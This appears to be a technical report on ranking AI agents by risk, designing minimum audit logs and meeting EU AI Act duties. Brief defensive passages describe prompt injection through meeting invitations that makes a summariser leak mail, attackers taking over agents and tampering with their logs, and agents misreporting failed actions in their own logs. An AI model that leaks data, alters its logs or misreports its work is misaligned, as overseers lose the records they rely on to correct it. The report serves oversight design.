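Suppose the company with six agents did this. Its first four likelihood bands end at 5%, 15%, 25% and 50%, and its first four impact bands end at $20,000, $100,000, $750,000 and $2.5 million. A fifth band on each scale covers anything higher.

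| Deployment | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 3 | 3 | 9 | $100,000 |
| Coding agent | 2 | 4 | 8 | $200,000 |
| Vendor-hosted CV screener | 2 | 4 | 8 | $100,000 |
| Read-only support agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | $10,000 |
| Sandboxed test agent | 1 | 5 | 5 | $60,000 |
| Meeting summariser | 4 | 1 | 4 | $3,000 |

The refund agent now outranks the coding agent, even though the coding agent's expected loss is twice as large. The support agent also outranks the test agent, whose expected loss is six times as large. Changing the test agent's p from 0.02 to 0.0005 doesn't change its score, because both values are below 5%.

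Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these problems are general. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps under 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequent failures tend to be minor and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random. The six agents roughly fit that pattern, and many real portfolios probably do too, since organisations put more controls on their most dangerous systems.

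*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains why risk scores shouldn't be multiplied. Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, like places in a race, so they give the order but not the distances. The paper repeats an example from Cox in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, but a US military standard would arguably rate it lower because each spill is negligible.

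Adding scores has similar problems. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent from 0 to 3 on twelve capabilities, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how far it keeps its state between sessions). The total is converted to a number between 0 and 1, which determines how closely the organisation monitors the agent. An agent with full marks for autonomy and nothing else gets 12 points out of 36, the same as an agent with one point for every capability. Wang and colleagues say the three groups call for different kinds of oversight, but the total doesn't show which kind an agent needs. The total also reflects little of the money at stake, because it measures agency. A very autonomous agent that tidies a folder of test files could outrank a refund agent that follows a script.

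Some practitioners defend matrices. Julian Talbot (2018) acknowledges their limits but says they make priority-setting somewhat more consistent, produce timely results in a workshop and start a discussion that can be more useful than the rating. A workshop can get most of these benefits by asking for percentages and dollar amounts instead. Krisper recommends estimating ranges rather than single values. For the test agent, a range of 0.0005 to 0.02 would show how little the company knows, which a likelihood score of 1 would hide.

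### Fixed rules instead of scores

An organisation can also sort its agents without any arithmetic. In R-BED, Srivastava proposes a list of rules in which the first one that fits a deployment sets its monitoring tier. The company with six agents might use these:

1. An agent that can make a payment, or any other change that nobody can reverse, goes in the top tier.
2. An agent that influences decisions about someone's job, credit or benefits goes in the top tier.
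3. An agent that can run code it has written goes in the top tier.
4. An agent that can change records goes in the middle tier.
5. Every other agent goes in the bottom tier.

The refund agent goes in the top tier under rule 1, the CV screener under rule 2, and the coding agent under rule 3. Rule 3 also puts the test agent there if it can run its own code. The support agent and the meeting summariser go in the bottom tier. Anyone with the inventory can check these results, and an owner cannot get a lower tier by arguing that a failure is unlikely.

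The rules also determine the test agent's tier without an estimate of p. Srivastava classifies a consequence by how bad it would be without controls, so a sandbox would not move the agent out of the top tier. Removing the agent's ability to run code would, because that ability put it there. This is a sensible way to treat untested controls, though Srivastava says the tier rules are a proposal without empirical validation.

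Rules are crude near their boundaries. Rule 1 treats an agent that can refund $5 like one that can transfer $5 million, unless someone adds a threshold. Rules also miss dangers their writers didn't think of, and Srivastava also reserves some monitoring effort for random audits. Rules don't rank agents within a tier, so they don't show where to begin when the top tier is large, as it is here with four of the six agents.

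The two methods work well together, with rules setting the tier and the ratio setting the order within it: test agent, refund agent, coding agent, CV screener. A company with 200 agents could have a program apply the rules to the inventory, then estimate p, L, r and c only for the agents in the top tier. If the test agent's p is too uncertain to use, the company can still log that agent early because it is the cheapest of the four to log.

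### A low-stakes agent with broad permissions

The meeting summariser is in the bottom tier because a bad summary does little damage. But if its developer gave it access to every employee's mailbox so that it could find agendas, and also let it send email, anyone who could put hidden instructions in a meeting invitation might get it to forward confidential messages.

If the chance of a leak is one in 100 a year and the loss would be $1 million, the agent's expected annual loss rises from $3,000 to $13,000. The agent's ratio rises from 0.06 to 0.26, higher than the support agent's. Rule 1 would move it straight to the top tier, since nobody can take back a sent email.

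Restricting the agent's access is the better first step here. A summariser can work with only the agendas of the meetings it attends, and a person can send the summary. Without the extra access, the agent belongs in the bottom tier again.

A permission score that adds points for every tool could rank an agent with dozens of harmless search tools above an agent with a single tool that makes payments. Narayanan and Nagaraj weight tools by severity and cap their total contribution, and they prove that under their formula the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. This also prevents an owner from manipulating the ranking through the tool count. But a combination of tools can be more dangerous than any of them separately. Reading mailboxes and sending email are both ordinary abilities, but an agent that has both can leak a mailbox's contents by email. Whoever ranks the agent should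 therefore consider the worst sequence of actions its permissions allow.

### Harmless agents in a chain

Suppose one agent reads emails from suppliers and updates their contact and bank details. Another checks that each invoice matches the details on file, and a third pays only the invoices that match. The email agent can't pay anyone, and the checking agent can't change anything. But if a fraudster emails a new account number and then an invoice, the three agents together will pay the fraudster.

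Each of these agents could pass its own tests. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that tests of separate agents do not cover how they behave together. IMDA recommends testing agents individually and as a group. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores an agent partly on whether its errors could trigger further errors in a chained workflow and whether it controls other agents. This helps only if the person scoring the agent knows about the chain, so the inventory should list who or what acts on each agent's output.

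Narayanan and Nagaraj map which agents in the inventory depend on which others. When an agent fails validation, their system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through other agents. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left the remaining ten running. This result follows from the system's design, so it confirms that the method works as designed but not that real failures spread this way.

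The same map, read in the other direction, helps decide what to log. The email agent should inherit the payment agent's tier, because a mistake in the bank details can end in a payment. Without some limit, this rule would put almost every agent in a well-connected company in the top tier. The inheritance can reasonably stop at an independent check, such as a phone call to the supplier on a number the company already had. The checking agent in the example isn't independent, because it compares the invoice with the details the fraudster supplied.

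Chains can also cross company boundaries. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. If the supplier used its own agent to send invoices, the company couldn't rank or log that agent, but it could still rank its own email agent as the point where outside information enters and record what arrives there.

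### A newly added tool

Suppose the support agent, which could only read customer records, gets a tool for issuing credits. Its past logs show how often it gave wrong answers, but they contain no credits, so they provide very little evidence of how often it will issue a wrong one.

*agent-risk* (2026) describes how to estimate the risk of a change to an agent before it runs, when the records are incomplete. The estimate includes every value of the risk that is consistent with the logs, so it can be a range instead of one number. For a new tool, the range may be wide. An organisation can rank the agent near the top of the range at first, then lower the ranking once there are enough records of the tool in use.

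If the support agent's L rises to $500,000 and nothing else changes, its ratio goes from 0.2 to 2.0 and it moves from fifth place to third. Rule 1 would also move it from the bottom tier to the top. The company should make this change before it switches on the tool, because it knows least about how the agent will use the tool in the first weeks.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) followed a similar order when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. According to IMDA, GovTech limited the first phase to its own employees and lower-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It also began setting up central logging and monitoring during this phase, to prepare for the agents' broader abilities in the second.

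### When to rank again

IMDA lists four kinds of event that should trigger a review: technical changes, such as a new model or a modified tool; changes in the business or the setting; odd or worsening behaviour; and new legal requirements. It suggests a light review for small prompt changes, a full review for a new model or a change in autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions.

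*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly rates a wording change as low-impact if permissions and tools stay the same, and a change to sensitive data access or external actions as high-impact. Both schemes are sensible for most edits, but a small prompt edit can still have a high impact if it raises the refund agent's limit and the payment service has no limit of its own. The reviewer should judge an edit by what it lets the agent do.

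Software can catch some changes that nobody reports. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, a new version of the underlying model, a failure in an upstream agent or a large shift in the agent's reasoning automatically changes the agent's status. The fingerprint of the instructions can reveal an edit that bypassed the normal process. Other changes need a person to report them, for example when the employee who approved refunds leaves and nobody takes over, or when another team starts feeding the agent's output into its own system.

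Some changes, such as a steady rise in the number of conversations, happen too gradually to trigger a reassessment. Srivastava proposes giving evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A change to one component then invalidates only the evidence that depends on it, and the rest remains valid until it expires. In the ranking, a new model would require a new estimate of p for the refund agent, but L could stay the same if the agent's permissions had not changed.

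A change in logging cost is also a reason to rank again, even if the risk stays the same. In the example, logging the CV screener costs $60,000 a year because the screener runs on the vendor's servers. If the vendor began to supply the records and the cost fell to $15,000, the screener's ratio would rise from 0.5 to 2.0, and it would move ahead of the coding agent.

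## What the minimum log must contain

Until an agent has full logging, it needs a record good enough to explain its failures. Minimum viable logging is the smallest record that lets someone who was not present tell what the agent did, under whose authority, on what inputs and with what effect.

### The reconstruction test

An organisation can test this definition by giving the record of one finished run to a competent person who had no part in building or operating the agent. That person writes down what happened, step by step. They may open anything the record refers to, such as an archived help page, but may not question the developers or run the agent again. If they have to guess at any step, the record is not detailed enough.

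Running the agent again would only show what it does now. The model may respond differently to the same input, and someone may have edited the agent's instructions or the pages it reads. Asking the agent to explain what it did doesn't help either, because it has no access to the earlier run without a record.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a similar test in its checklist for the EU's AI Act. Developers should check whether the time, the model version and the stage of the process are enough to reconstruct each event and the chain it belongs to. They would not be enough for the kettle refund, because none of them would lead an investigator to the outdated help page.

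To pass the test, the log only has to show what happened. To judge that the refund was wrong, the investigator also needs the shop's actual returns policy from that day. The shop can keep dated copies of its policies separately, since one copy serves every run.

Some agents can do harm through their output alone, without calling any tool. For example, the support agent might tell a customer that she cannot return a faulty kettle when she can. The same applies to a CV screener that produces only a score. Even the minimum log must therefore include these agents' outputs.

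The log must include both failed and successful operations. If the payment service rejects a £5,000 refund, nothing has changed, but the attempt may be the first sign that something is wrong with the agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, part of its guidance on agents, warns that nobody can reconstruct the full sequence without the successful operations.

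### A complete record of the kettle refund

The investigator has to answer seven questions to explain the refund. The table shows log entries that would be enough to answer them. The dates and identifiers are invented, and the refund is dated 10 March 2026.

| Question | Entries in the record |
|---|---|
| Which agent was it, in which version? | Refund agent, configuration 14; exact model version reported by the provider; instructions, version 9; tool definitions, version 6 |
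| On whose authority did it act? | Request from signed-in customer C-3302; agent's own account, with permission to refund up to £50; owner: head of customer support |
| What did it receive and retrieve? | Customer message M-881; help page "Returns", version of 3 June 2024; order 4471, £38, delivered 28 January 2026 |
| Which tools did it call, with which arguments? | 09:14:06, order look-up: order 4471. 09:14:11, refund: order 4471, £38, original card |
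| Which check or approval applied? | Payment service's refund limit, version 3: passed, £38 against £50. Human approval: not required |
| What changed? | Payment P-609, £38, confirmed by the payment service at 09:14:12; order status changed from "delivered" to "refunded" |
| How do the records link? | Run R-207, no parent run; look-up R-207-1 came before refund R-207-2; payment service stored R-207-2 with P-609 |

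With these entries, an outsider can trace the loss to the outdated help page and see that the payment service checked only the amount.

This record would take up about 2 KB. Logs for 100,000 conversations would total 200 MB and cost about 10 cents to ingest at the AWS price of $0.50 per GB. A 72-step coding session might need 40 KB, so ingesting logs for 100,000 sessions would cost about $2.

The record is small because it refers to the customer's message and the help page instead of copying them, so the shop has to keep both for as long as it keeps the record. If the help-page software overwrites old versions, the harness can store the text of each version once.

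The harness should also write two entries for each tool call, one before the tool runs and one after. *Agentic process evidence* describes such a pair, joined by a shared identifier. If the harness crashes just after requesting a refund, the first entry records the request, and because the second is missing, the investigator knows to check with the payment service.

### What each missing field hides

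Without the version entries, the investigator could still explain this refund, but she could not tell whether the problem still exists, because the shop may have changed the agent's instructions since March. She also could not find the other refunds the agent issued under the same configuration.

The log would need to record more than the model's name. To check whether a deployed agent is the one its operator documented, Zhao compares the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as an approval step, with the versions in force. A harness may also request a model by a general name, which the provider resolves to a dated version. *Agentic process evidence* has separate fields for the model requested and the model used.

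Without the authority entries, the log would contain only a valid request from the agent's account. The investigator could not tell whether the customer started the run or an employee did while testing the agent on a live order. Nor could they tell whether the shop had allowed the agent to refund £38.

Omitting the help page from the log does the most damage in this case, because the other entries fit two explanations. The agent may have received the correct policy and ignored it, in which case the shop should change the agent's instructions, or it may have followed an outdated policy, in which case the shop should delete the page it came from. An incomplete entry can be even worse. If the log names the page but not its version, and someone has since corrected the limit to 30 days, the investigator will open the corrected page and wrongly blame the model.

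If the log records only the tool's name, an investigator can tell that the agent requested a refund, but not for which order or how much. At least one draft standard has this gap. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) set out draft rules that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has since adopted and renamed. Zhao points out that the renamed draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but omit arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

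Without the entries on checks, nobody can tell whether a person approved the refund, a rule allowed it or there was no check at all. A blank field would be just as unhelpful, so the record above has "not required" where an approver's name would go. Zhao's teaching case includes an email whose log entry records no permission and has no identifier linking it to other records. The firm had also lost that hour of its authorisation server's log while moving its storage, so nobody can establish whether anyone approved the email.

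The entry should also name who or what checked the result. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a system should call something "verified" only if it identifies the validator, the evidence the validator used and how separate the validator was from the agent. The payment service's check on the refund deserves more trust than the agent's own check.

If the record lacks the effect, it shows a request for £38 but not whether the money left the shop. If the payment service was slow to respond, the harness might have sent the request again, and the customer would have received £76.

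The links matter more when the shop is busier. The investigator can match the agent's entry to the payment by time and amount if the shop issued only one refund that morning, but probably not if it issued hundreds, several of them for £38.

When agents pass work to one another, each agent's record also needs the identifier of the run that called it, so that the records can be linked. Another draft submitted to the IETF proposes passing audit information along with the task so that an auditor can connect the user's intent to the delegation, the authorisation and the action. When several teams or companies are involved, someone has to be responsible for this, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents.

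The minimum log could omit many common fields, such as token counts, response times and the cost of each model call, without making any of the seven questions harder to answer. Engineers need these fields to run the service, but they add almost nothing to an account of the refund.

### How the published lists compare

A span is the record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies the fields for spans that record calls to an agent. It is still in development, as are the project's conventions for model calls.

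The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), sets testable security requirements for AI systems at three levels. The first level applies to every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Version 1.0 covers logging in chapter 12. An earlier draft, *C13 Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, put its basic logging requirement at the first level and gave examples of the metadata to record.

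*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It compared logging tools on ten criteria: three for where a tool records, five for what it records and two for how it records.

| Question | OpenTelemetry | OWASP, earlier draft | AWS | Criteria in Wang, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version? | Agent ID and version, model name, when available | Model version; version of the instructions | Agent ID | Execution context |
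| On whose authority? | No required or recommended field | User ID | Not listed | Permission information |
| What did it receive? | Messages and instructions, opt-in | Fingerprint of the input | Not listed | Input and result |
| Which tools and arguments? | Standard field names for arguments and call ID | Not listed | Operation type | Input and result |
| Which check or approval? | No required or recommended field | Safety filter's decisions | Not listed | Permission information, in part |
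| What changed? | Error type, if the operation failed | Not listed | Outcome | Input and result |
| How do the records link? | Conversation ID, when available | Session ID | Trace ID; session ID | Execution; communication |

The survey's criteria come closest to covering every question, but they are categories for comparing research tools, so a company could not use them as a specification. The three practical lists leave out much of what an investigator would need, especially about authority and approval.

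Wang, Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in research tools, most of which record inputs, outputs and running conditions, while fewer record permissions or reasoning. Their explanation is that software can observe a model call or a tool's result directly, but someone has to deliberately attach the permission to the action. This probably explains the weakness in the practical lists too, since logging software grew out of tools for finding slow or broken services.

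A product can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions without recording the agent's version if the application never supplies one. OpenTelemetry has names for a retrieval query and the documents it returned, but its examples give only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. The shop would have to make sure the identifier pointed to a single version of the help page.

The sharpest disagreement about inputs is over whether to log their content. OWASP's draft specifies that systems should not log prompts or responses by default, and it includes a fingerprint of the input instead. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text that changes if the text changes. If the shop has an archived help page, the fingerprint can confirm that the agent received exactly that page. The fingerprint can't be turned back into text, however, so it is useless if nobody kept the page. The draft's default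 protects personal data, but it passes the reconstruction test only if the organisation keeps the originals elsewhere.

AWS's list has a different gap, in that it doesn't ask for the action's arguments. An entry with the operation type "refund" and the outcome "success" would have every field AWS names for the action itself, even if it left out the amount and the order number. According to Zhao, OWASP does ask for such arguments in its separate list of the top risks for agents.

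A company that already uses OpenTelemetry should keep OpenTelemetry's field names where they exist, since other software can read them. It can add its own fields for the person behind the request, the permission, the approval and the confirmed effect.

### Whether reasoning belongs in the minimum

AWS lists "decision rationale" as a standard field for every operation an agent performs. The Singapore Consensus goes further and asks developers to log how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. OWASP's draft would leave most of this out by default, because reasoning is usually part of the model's response.

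Logging an agent's reasoning can save an investigator a lot of time. If the refund agent had written "the returns page allows 60 days", the investigator would see the cause at once. With only the minimum record, the investigator has to open the archived page and notice the number. In the Singapore tests on welfare applications, the reasoning also showed that the same visible error had two different causes.

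But reasoning text is only more model output. It proves that the model produced those words before the action, though they may be an incomplete or mistaken account of what led to it. It also cannot prove anything about the world outside the model. If the refund agent wrote "a manager has approved this", the investigator would still have to look for the approval in a system the manager uses. Zhao similarly argues that even a complete set of records cannot show what a person understood when approving an email.

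Some agents cannot fill the rationale field because their providers encrypt the reasoning. A company that requires a rationale anyway may get one that a model wrote afterwards. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe a tool called Watson, which infers possible reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs. They note that this reasoning does not come from the original agent. It might help a developer find a fault, but it would mislead an auditor who mistook it for a record of the run.

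Reasoning traces also tend to include personal details the agent has read. AWS lists these traces as a standard field but warns against putting personal data or credentials in them, so they are among the riskiest fields to keep.

The minimum log should therefore leave out the agent's reasoning. An investigator can answer all seven questions without it, and the organisation can add it for agents that get full logs. As a compromise, the organisation can require the agent to name the document it relied on for each consequential action. The model may name the wrong document, but a program can compare its answer with the list of pages the harness supplied and flag as false any citation of a page the agent never received.

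The log should include any reason given to a person affected by a decision. If an employer tells a rejected applicant that she lacked a required qualification, that explanation is part of what the employer did, whether or not it describes how the screening agent reached its score.

### Where to capture the record

The shop could record the refund in its harness, at a gateway, at the model provider or in the payment service. Each place exposes different information about the same run.

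| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Configuration, retrieved pages, order of steps, tool calls and results | Actions of other programs that a tool starts |
| Gateway | Every model call or tool call that passes through, for many agents at once | Calls that take another route; steps inside the harness |
| Model provider | Exact model version, complete input and response | Whether a requested tool ran, and what it changed |
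| Target system, such as the payment service | What changed, when, and under which account | The agent's inputs and configuration; often the person behind the request |

Most of the tools compared by Wang, Sun and colleagues record activity from inside the agent's software. A smaller group intercepts calls at a boundary, and only a few do both. Boundary tools can capture activity that the agent's software does not report, but someone then has to work out which agent and task each event belongs to.

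A gateway is attractive to a company with many old agents. *Agentic process evidence* notes that a proxy, a gateway placed in the path of the agent's calls, works even if the harness produces no events. One installation could therefore give dozens of agents a basic record. If model calls pass through the gateway, it can also capture the text of the outdated help page, because the harness sends that text to the model. It would probably not capture the page's version, and it would miss any tool that runs inside the harness without making an outside call.

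The provider's records are the easiest to overestimate. The provider can see that the model requested a £38 refund, and the model's next input may include the result the harness reported. If the harness reported success by mistake, the provider's record would contain the same mistake.

The shop needs to log the refund agent in two places. It should record the inputs in the harness and the effect in the payment service, with the same call identifier in both so that it can compare the records. If the payment service made 315 refunds under the agent's account in March and the harness logged 312, three refunds are unexplained. Zhao requires this comparison in both directions, because a logged refund without a matching payment also needs explaining. The call may have failed, or the log entry may be false.

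### Agents that run on a vendor's servers

The company in the ranking example cannot add code to its CV screener, which runs on a vendor's servers, but it can log its calls to the screener. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for this by distinguishing agents that run inside the caller's program from those it calls as remote services.

The recruitment checklist includes the same kind of boundary record, covering requests to outside AI components, the outputs they return, and their identifiers or versions. For one applicant, the company could record which CV and job description it sent, when it sent them, the score it received, and what the recruiter then did. If the vendor does not disclose the version, the entry should be "unknown", because a blank could mean that someone forgot to fill it in.

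This record is enough to reconstruct what the company did. For example, an outsider could establish that the applicant scored 31 out of 100 and that the recruiter rejected her four minutes later. If the recruitment system logs when someone opens a file, the outsider could also establish that the recruiter hadn't opened her CV before rejecting her. Nobody could establish from this record why she scored 31, because the vendor holds the instructions and any other input its model received.

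To narrow the gap, the company should ask the vendor to agree in the contract to return a run identifier with each score, keep the corresponding record, and give notice when it changes the model or the instructions. The identifier matters most, because without it the company cannot tell the vendor which record it needs. If a vendor's agent also makes changes in the company's own systems, the company can record those changes there without the vendor's help.

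### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that writes its own log can leave out actions or describe them wrongly, even without intending to deceive. For example, a model that summarises its actions at the end of a run may report a failed refund as successful. The harness, rather than the model, should write each entry from the actual call and its result.

A more serious problem is that an attacker who takes over the agent could erase the evidence of the attack, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out. The paper reports that the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

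*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four widely used agents that run on computers their users control. In all four, the software that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the software that processed incoming data. If one of these agents keeps its log as an ordinary file on the same computer, an attacker who takes control of the agent through a malicious message may be able to edit the log.

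The first defence is to move log entries quickly to a separate store. GovTech's *Logging and Monitoring*, a set of controls for Singapore's government systems, requires logs to be stored in a different system or component from the one that produced them, and recommends sending each entry as soon as possible after the event. The harness should be able to add entries to the separate store but not change or delete them, and the agent's tools should have no access to it.

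Some storage services also prevent administrators from changing stored data. AWS recommends its own Amazon S3, with the Object Lock setting, for logs needed for compliance.

In a hash chain, each new entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so later changes can be detected. If someone alters the refund from £38 to £18, the fingerprint stored in the next entry no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint and hide the change, so another party should regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint. In Zhao's example, the agent's log has signatures and a hash chain, but nobody outside the firm holds such a copy.

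None of these methods reveals an action that the harness never recorded, so the shop still needs the comparison with the payment service's records.

A coding agent that can run arbitrary commands needs more separation, because it may be able to change the harness itself. The organisation should capture at least part of that agent's record at a gateway or in the operating system, under an account the agent cannot use.

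The organisation also has to decide what happens when the log store is unavailable. If the harness cannot save the first entry for a refund, it should hold the refund until it can, because the money may not be recoverable. A meeting summariser can reasonably carry on and send its entries later. *Agentic process evidence* similarly proposes blocking the release of code that lacks a verifiable record of the agent's work.

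### Getting the logging code written

Many teams will ask a coding agent to add these entries to their harnesses, but the agent may not do so. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) studied 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) by coding agents in 81 open-source projects. They reported that agents failed to comply with 67% of constructive requests about logging.

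The study concerns the log statements that agents put into the software they write. It did not examine records of the agents' own behaviour, so it provides no evidence that agents avoid being logged.

The 67% also comes from only 15 cases. Of the 1,308 pull requests with visible instructions, 61 had any instruction about logging, and in 15 of those the instruction was in the task description. Agents failed to follow 10 of these 15 instructions, two of which asked for logs to be removed. If we count only requests to add or change logs, and include those in the projects' general instruction files, agents failed in 41 of 49 cases, or 84%. But Ouatiti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agents may never have received the instruction files.

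Agents followed 3 of the 11 detailed logging requests in task descriptions and 2 of the 4 vague ones, which are too few to show whether detail helped. Pull requests with logging instructions changed logging 14.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to logging, usually without commenting on the problem during review.

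Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automated checks that block code without the required logging. For the refund agent, such a check could send a made-up refund through a test copy of the harness and reject the new version if any of the table's entries is missing. The check would miss some errors, because a field can be full but wrong. The harness might, for instance, record the current version of the help page instead of the one it retrieved. An engineer should therefore occasionally ask a colleague who knows nothing about a made-up refund to work out from its record what happened, and then compare the colleague's account with the real events.

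## What laws and official guidance require

The law requires organisations to keep records of some agents, regardless of where those agents fall in the organisation's own risk ranking. Some of the most detailed duties are in the EU's AI Act, and they start to apply in December 2027. Under the Act, whether a system needs logs depends mainly on its purpose, whereas a risk ranking also takes into account what an agent can access and how freely it acts. An agent can therefore rank high for risk but have no logging duty under the Act, or vice versa.

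### The AI Act's logging duties

The duties apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including recruitment, education and migration control. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For the CV screener in the ranking example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built a screener for its own use would be both.

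The European Commission's *Article 12* requires providers to build high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, so a recruiter's notes would not be enough. The log must cover events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after release, or help the deployer monitor it in use.

The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* includes the definition of a substantial modification, which is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the CV screener's vendor replaced the underlying model, that might qualify, so the log would need to show when it happened.

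Article 12 lists required log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This list would fail the reconstruction test for an agent because it leaves out the system's version and everything that happened after the match. It also omits inputs that led to no match, so nobody could use the log to study the people the system missed.

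Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) (published by activeMind.legal) requires the same of deployers. The appropriate period may be longer than six months. For example, if applicants in some country had a year to bring a discrimination claim, logs from a CV screener there should probably be kept for at least a year.

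Article 26(6) covers only logs "under its control", so an employer may have nothing to keep if the agent runs on a vendor's servers and the vendor holds every log. The employer's record of its own calls to the screener is arguably outside the article too, because the screener did not generate it. The employer should keep that record anyway, since it may have no other way to answer a complaint.

Financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the documents that EU financial-services law already requires, according to the text quoted by Cyberday, which sells compliance software. A bank that screened CVs with an agent would therefore have to check its existing record-keeping rules as well as the six-month minimum.

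The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company could test retrieval by asking an employee to find the log of one screening from five months ago.

None of these duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. According to *Agentic process evidence*, Regulation 2026/1744 set the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Employers should still plan for these duties when they next negotiate with a vendor, because a two-year contract signed in October 2026 would run ten months past the Annex III date.

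### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 sets out what the log must help people do, but not which of an agent's steps it must record. *Agentic process evidence* points out that the Act also defines no format for an agent session. The text does not settle whether a single entry per CV, with the time, version and score, is enough, or whether the vendor must log every prompt, tool call and response.

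The EU normally fills gaps like this with technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. The main candidate for logging is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that European standards bodies have been preparing to adopt. As of May 2026, no ISO standard on AI system logging was final. A provider without a harmonised standard to follow must describe in the system's technical documentation how it meets the requirements.

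Other rules leave the same gap. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, will require manufacturers to list their software's components, but that list would not show what a coding agent did while it wrote the software. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires a documented policy but does not specify a session log.

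OWASP's voluntary security standard is more specific. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a requirement from version 1.0 that covers security-critical actions an AI system initiates. The log must include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome of the decision. A company that copied this requirement into a vendor's contract would have more to enforce than Article 12 gives it.

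*Agentic process evidence* also proposes a format, which links signed session logs to an outcome such as a code change or a support ticket. The proposal comes from employees of JFrog, which sells the kind of storage the format needs. The format's fields for the harness's version and an accountable owner are mandatory, but those for the model and the tools are optional. A company could therefore follow the format and still be unable to tell which model the agent used. The paper warns that adopting the format does not certify compliance.

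### Metadata or full content for the CV screener

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* turns the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Researchers developed the checklist with staff at a bank, for a recruitment system that relies on another company's language model. One question about Article 12 is whether the system logs only metadata or the complete content, which the checklist leaves to the developer to decide.

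Suppose an applicant for an engineering job complains that the screener gave her 31 out of 100, below the employer's cut-off of 40. The job requires a degree, and she has one. The screener first extracts each applicant's details into a structured profile, then scores the profile. Extraction is difficult because CV layouts vary so much, and here it missed a text box containing her degree. The CV on file shows the degree and the metadata shows the score of 31, but only the extracted profile shows that the scoring model never received the degree.

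| What someone may need to establish | Metadata only | With full content |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the screener scored her? | Yes | Yes |
| Did scores fall after the vendor changed the model? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the employer use the screener for a job it was not meant for? | Yes, if the log includes the type of job | Yes |
| Did the scoring model receive her degree? | No | Yes |
| Why did the model give her 31? | No | Partly |

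The checklist also has a question about what the developer records for each event the system flags as a risk. Its examples include a copy of the input, the model version and the user who requested the decision. Keeping content only for flagged events would save space and expose less personal data, but it would not help this applicant. The extraction caused no error message, and a score of 31 is too far below the cut-off to be flagged as borderline. By the time she complains, the system can copy the input only if it already kept the profile.

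The screener should therefore keep the metadata and extracted profile for every applicant for as long as complaints are likely, within the limits of data-protection law. It could keep prompts and complete responses only for flagged cases and a random sample.

The employer needs to keep some log entries of its own. If it finds a serious risk, the Act requires it to suspend the screener without undue delay. The checklist suggests measuring the time from the first risk flag to the suspension, which is possible only if someone logged both.

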